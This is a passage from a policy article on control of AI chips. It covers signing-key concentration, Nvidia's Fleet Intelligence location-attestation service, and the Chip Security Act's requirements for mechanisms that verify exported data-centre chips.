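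The argument about single points of failure is less convincing as a defence of the present arrangement, because Nvidia's GPUs already depend on Nvidia's firmware-signing key. Someone who stole the key could sign firmware that stops a GPU from working. They would have to install it on each GPU, so the key alone wouldn't let them turn GPUs off remotely, but control is already concentrated in one company. Nvidia's examples also include CT scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles, whereas the main bill in Congress covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

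Petrie, who supports chip controls, says owners would probably prefer occasional licence requests to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips. Under Petrie's proposal, outside researchers would test the design and earn bounties for finding flaws. The vendor wouldn't decide who gets licences, because it might, for example, want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. Petrie also argues that the vendor could gain, since governments might allow exports of licensed chips that they would otherwise ban. Baker and colleagues, who also support controls, accept that verification could centralise power and expose sensitive information, so they want safeguards.

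Both sides think concentrated control is dangerous, but they disagree about whether dividing it among several keyholders makes it safe enough. Dividing control doesn't make a firmware licence safe enough, at least while the vendor can replace the firmware without anyone else's approval.

### Nvidia's location software

Since that post, Nvidia has moved some way towards tracking its chips. Later in 2025 it described an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators, and repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that a prototype could estimate a GPU's location from the round-trip time to Nvidia's attestation servers.

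The service, called Fleet Intelligence, now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has not given a start date. It will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are still there, which is sensible because a visit doesn't rely on a device key.

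According to Nvidia's general-release announcement, the service checks GPUs daily or on demand through the company's remote attestation service. The results therefore depend on the device-identity, manifest-signing and attestation-service keys. Nvidia controls all of these except the secrets inside each GPU. It doesn't explain in the announcement who can use the keys, where it stores them or how it would replace a stolen one.

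The attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. An H100 can join the service and report its temperature and power use, but can't use it to prove its identity. The software can't change a GPU's settings or turn it off. If an operator removes the software or disconnects a smuggled GPU, the service stops receiving data about that GPU, and someone has to check on it in person.

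### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require something similar. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to its official text (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The act is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders plan to add to the annual defence bill.

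The other two measures would limit sales of chips and chip-making machines to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objects to all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious report that Scott had "signaled" support. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

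The version that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The amendment names three acceptable kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
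- regular statements from a trusted company, normally American, that it can account for all its chips (the amendment calls these "attestations", but no cryptography is involved);
- location checks by timed messages to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.

Only the third needs keys in the chip. The amendment also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), so it would not create offline licensing.

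Industry representatives and lawmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its new requirement for neoclouds suggests that it thinks some form of location check is workable.

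Huizenga's amendment doesn't mention signing keys or say who would run the trusted server or what should happen after a key theft. Either of two provisions could still lead to rules on how vendors store their keys. Within two years, the department would have to study how easily people could tamper with the mechanisms or get around them, and what it would cost to do so on a large scale. It would also have to prioritize cybersecurity risks when it considered stronger requirements.

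The expected budget also suggests that the keys would stay with the vendors. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate lists no spending on running servers or guarding keys.

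The amendment allows but doesn't require a rule that companies tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. The department could then learn of missing chips that stop responding. But a computer with an extracted device key would keep sending correct responses, so there would be no failure to report.
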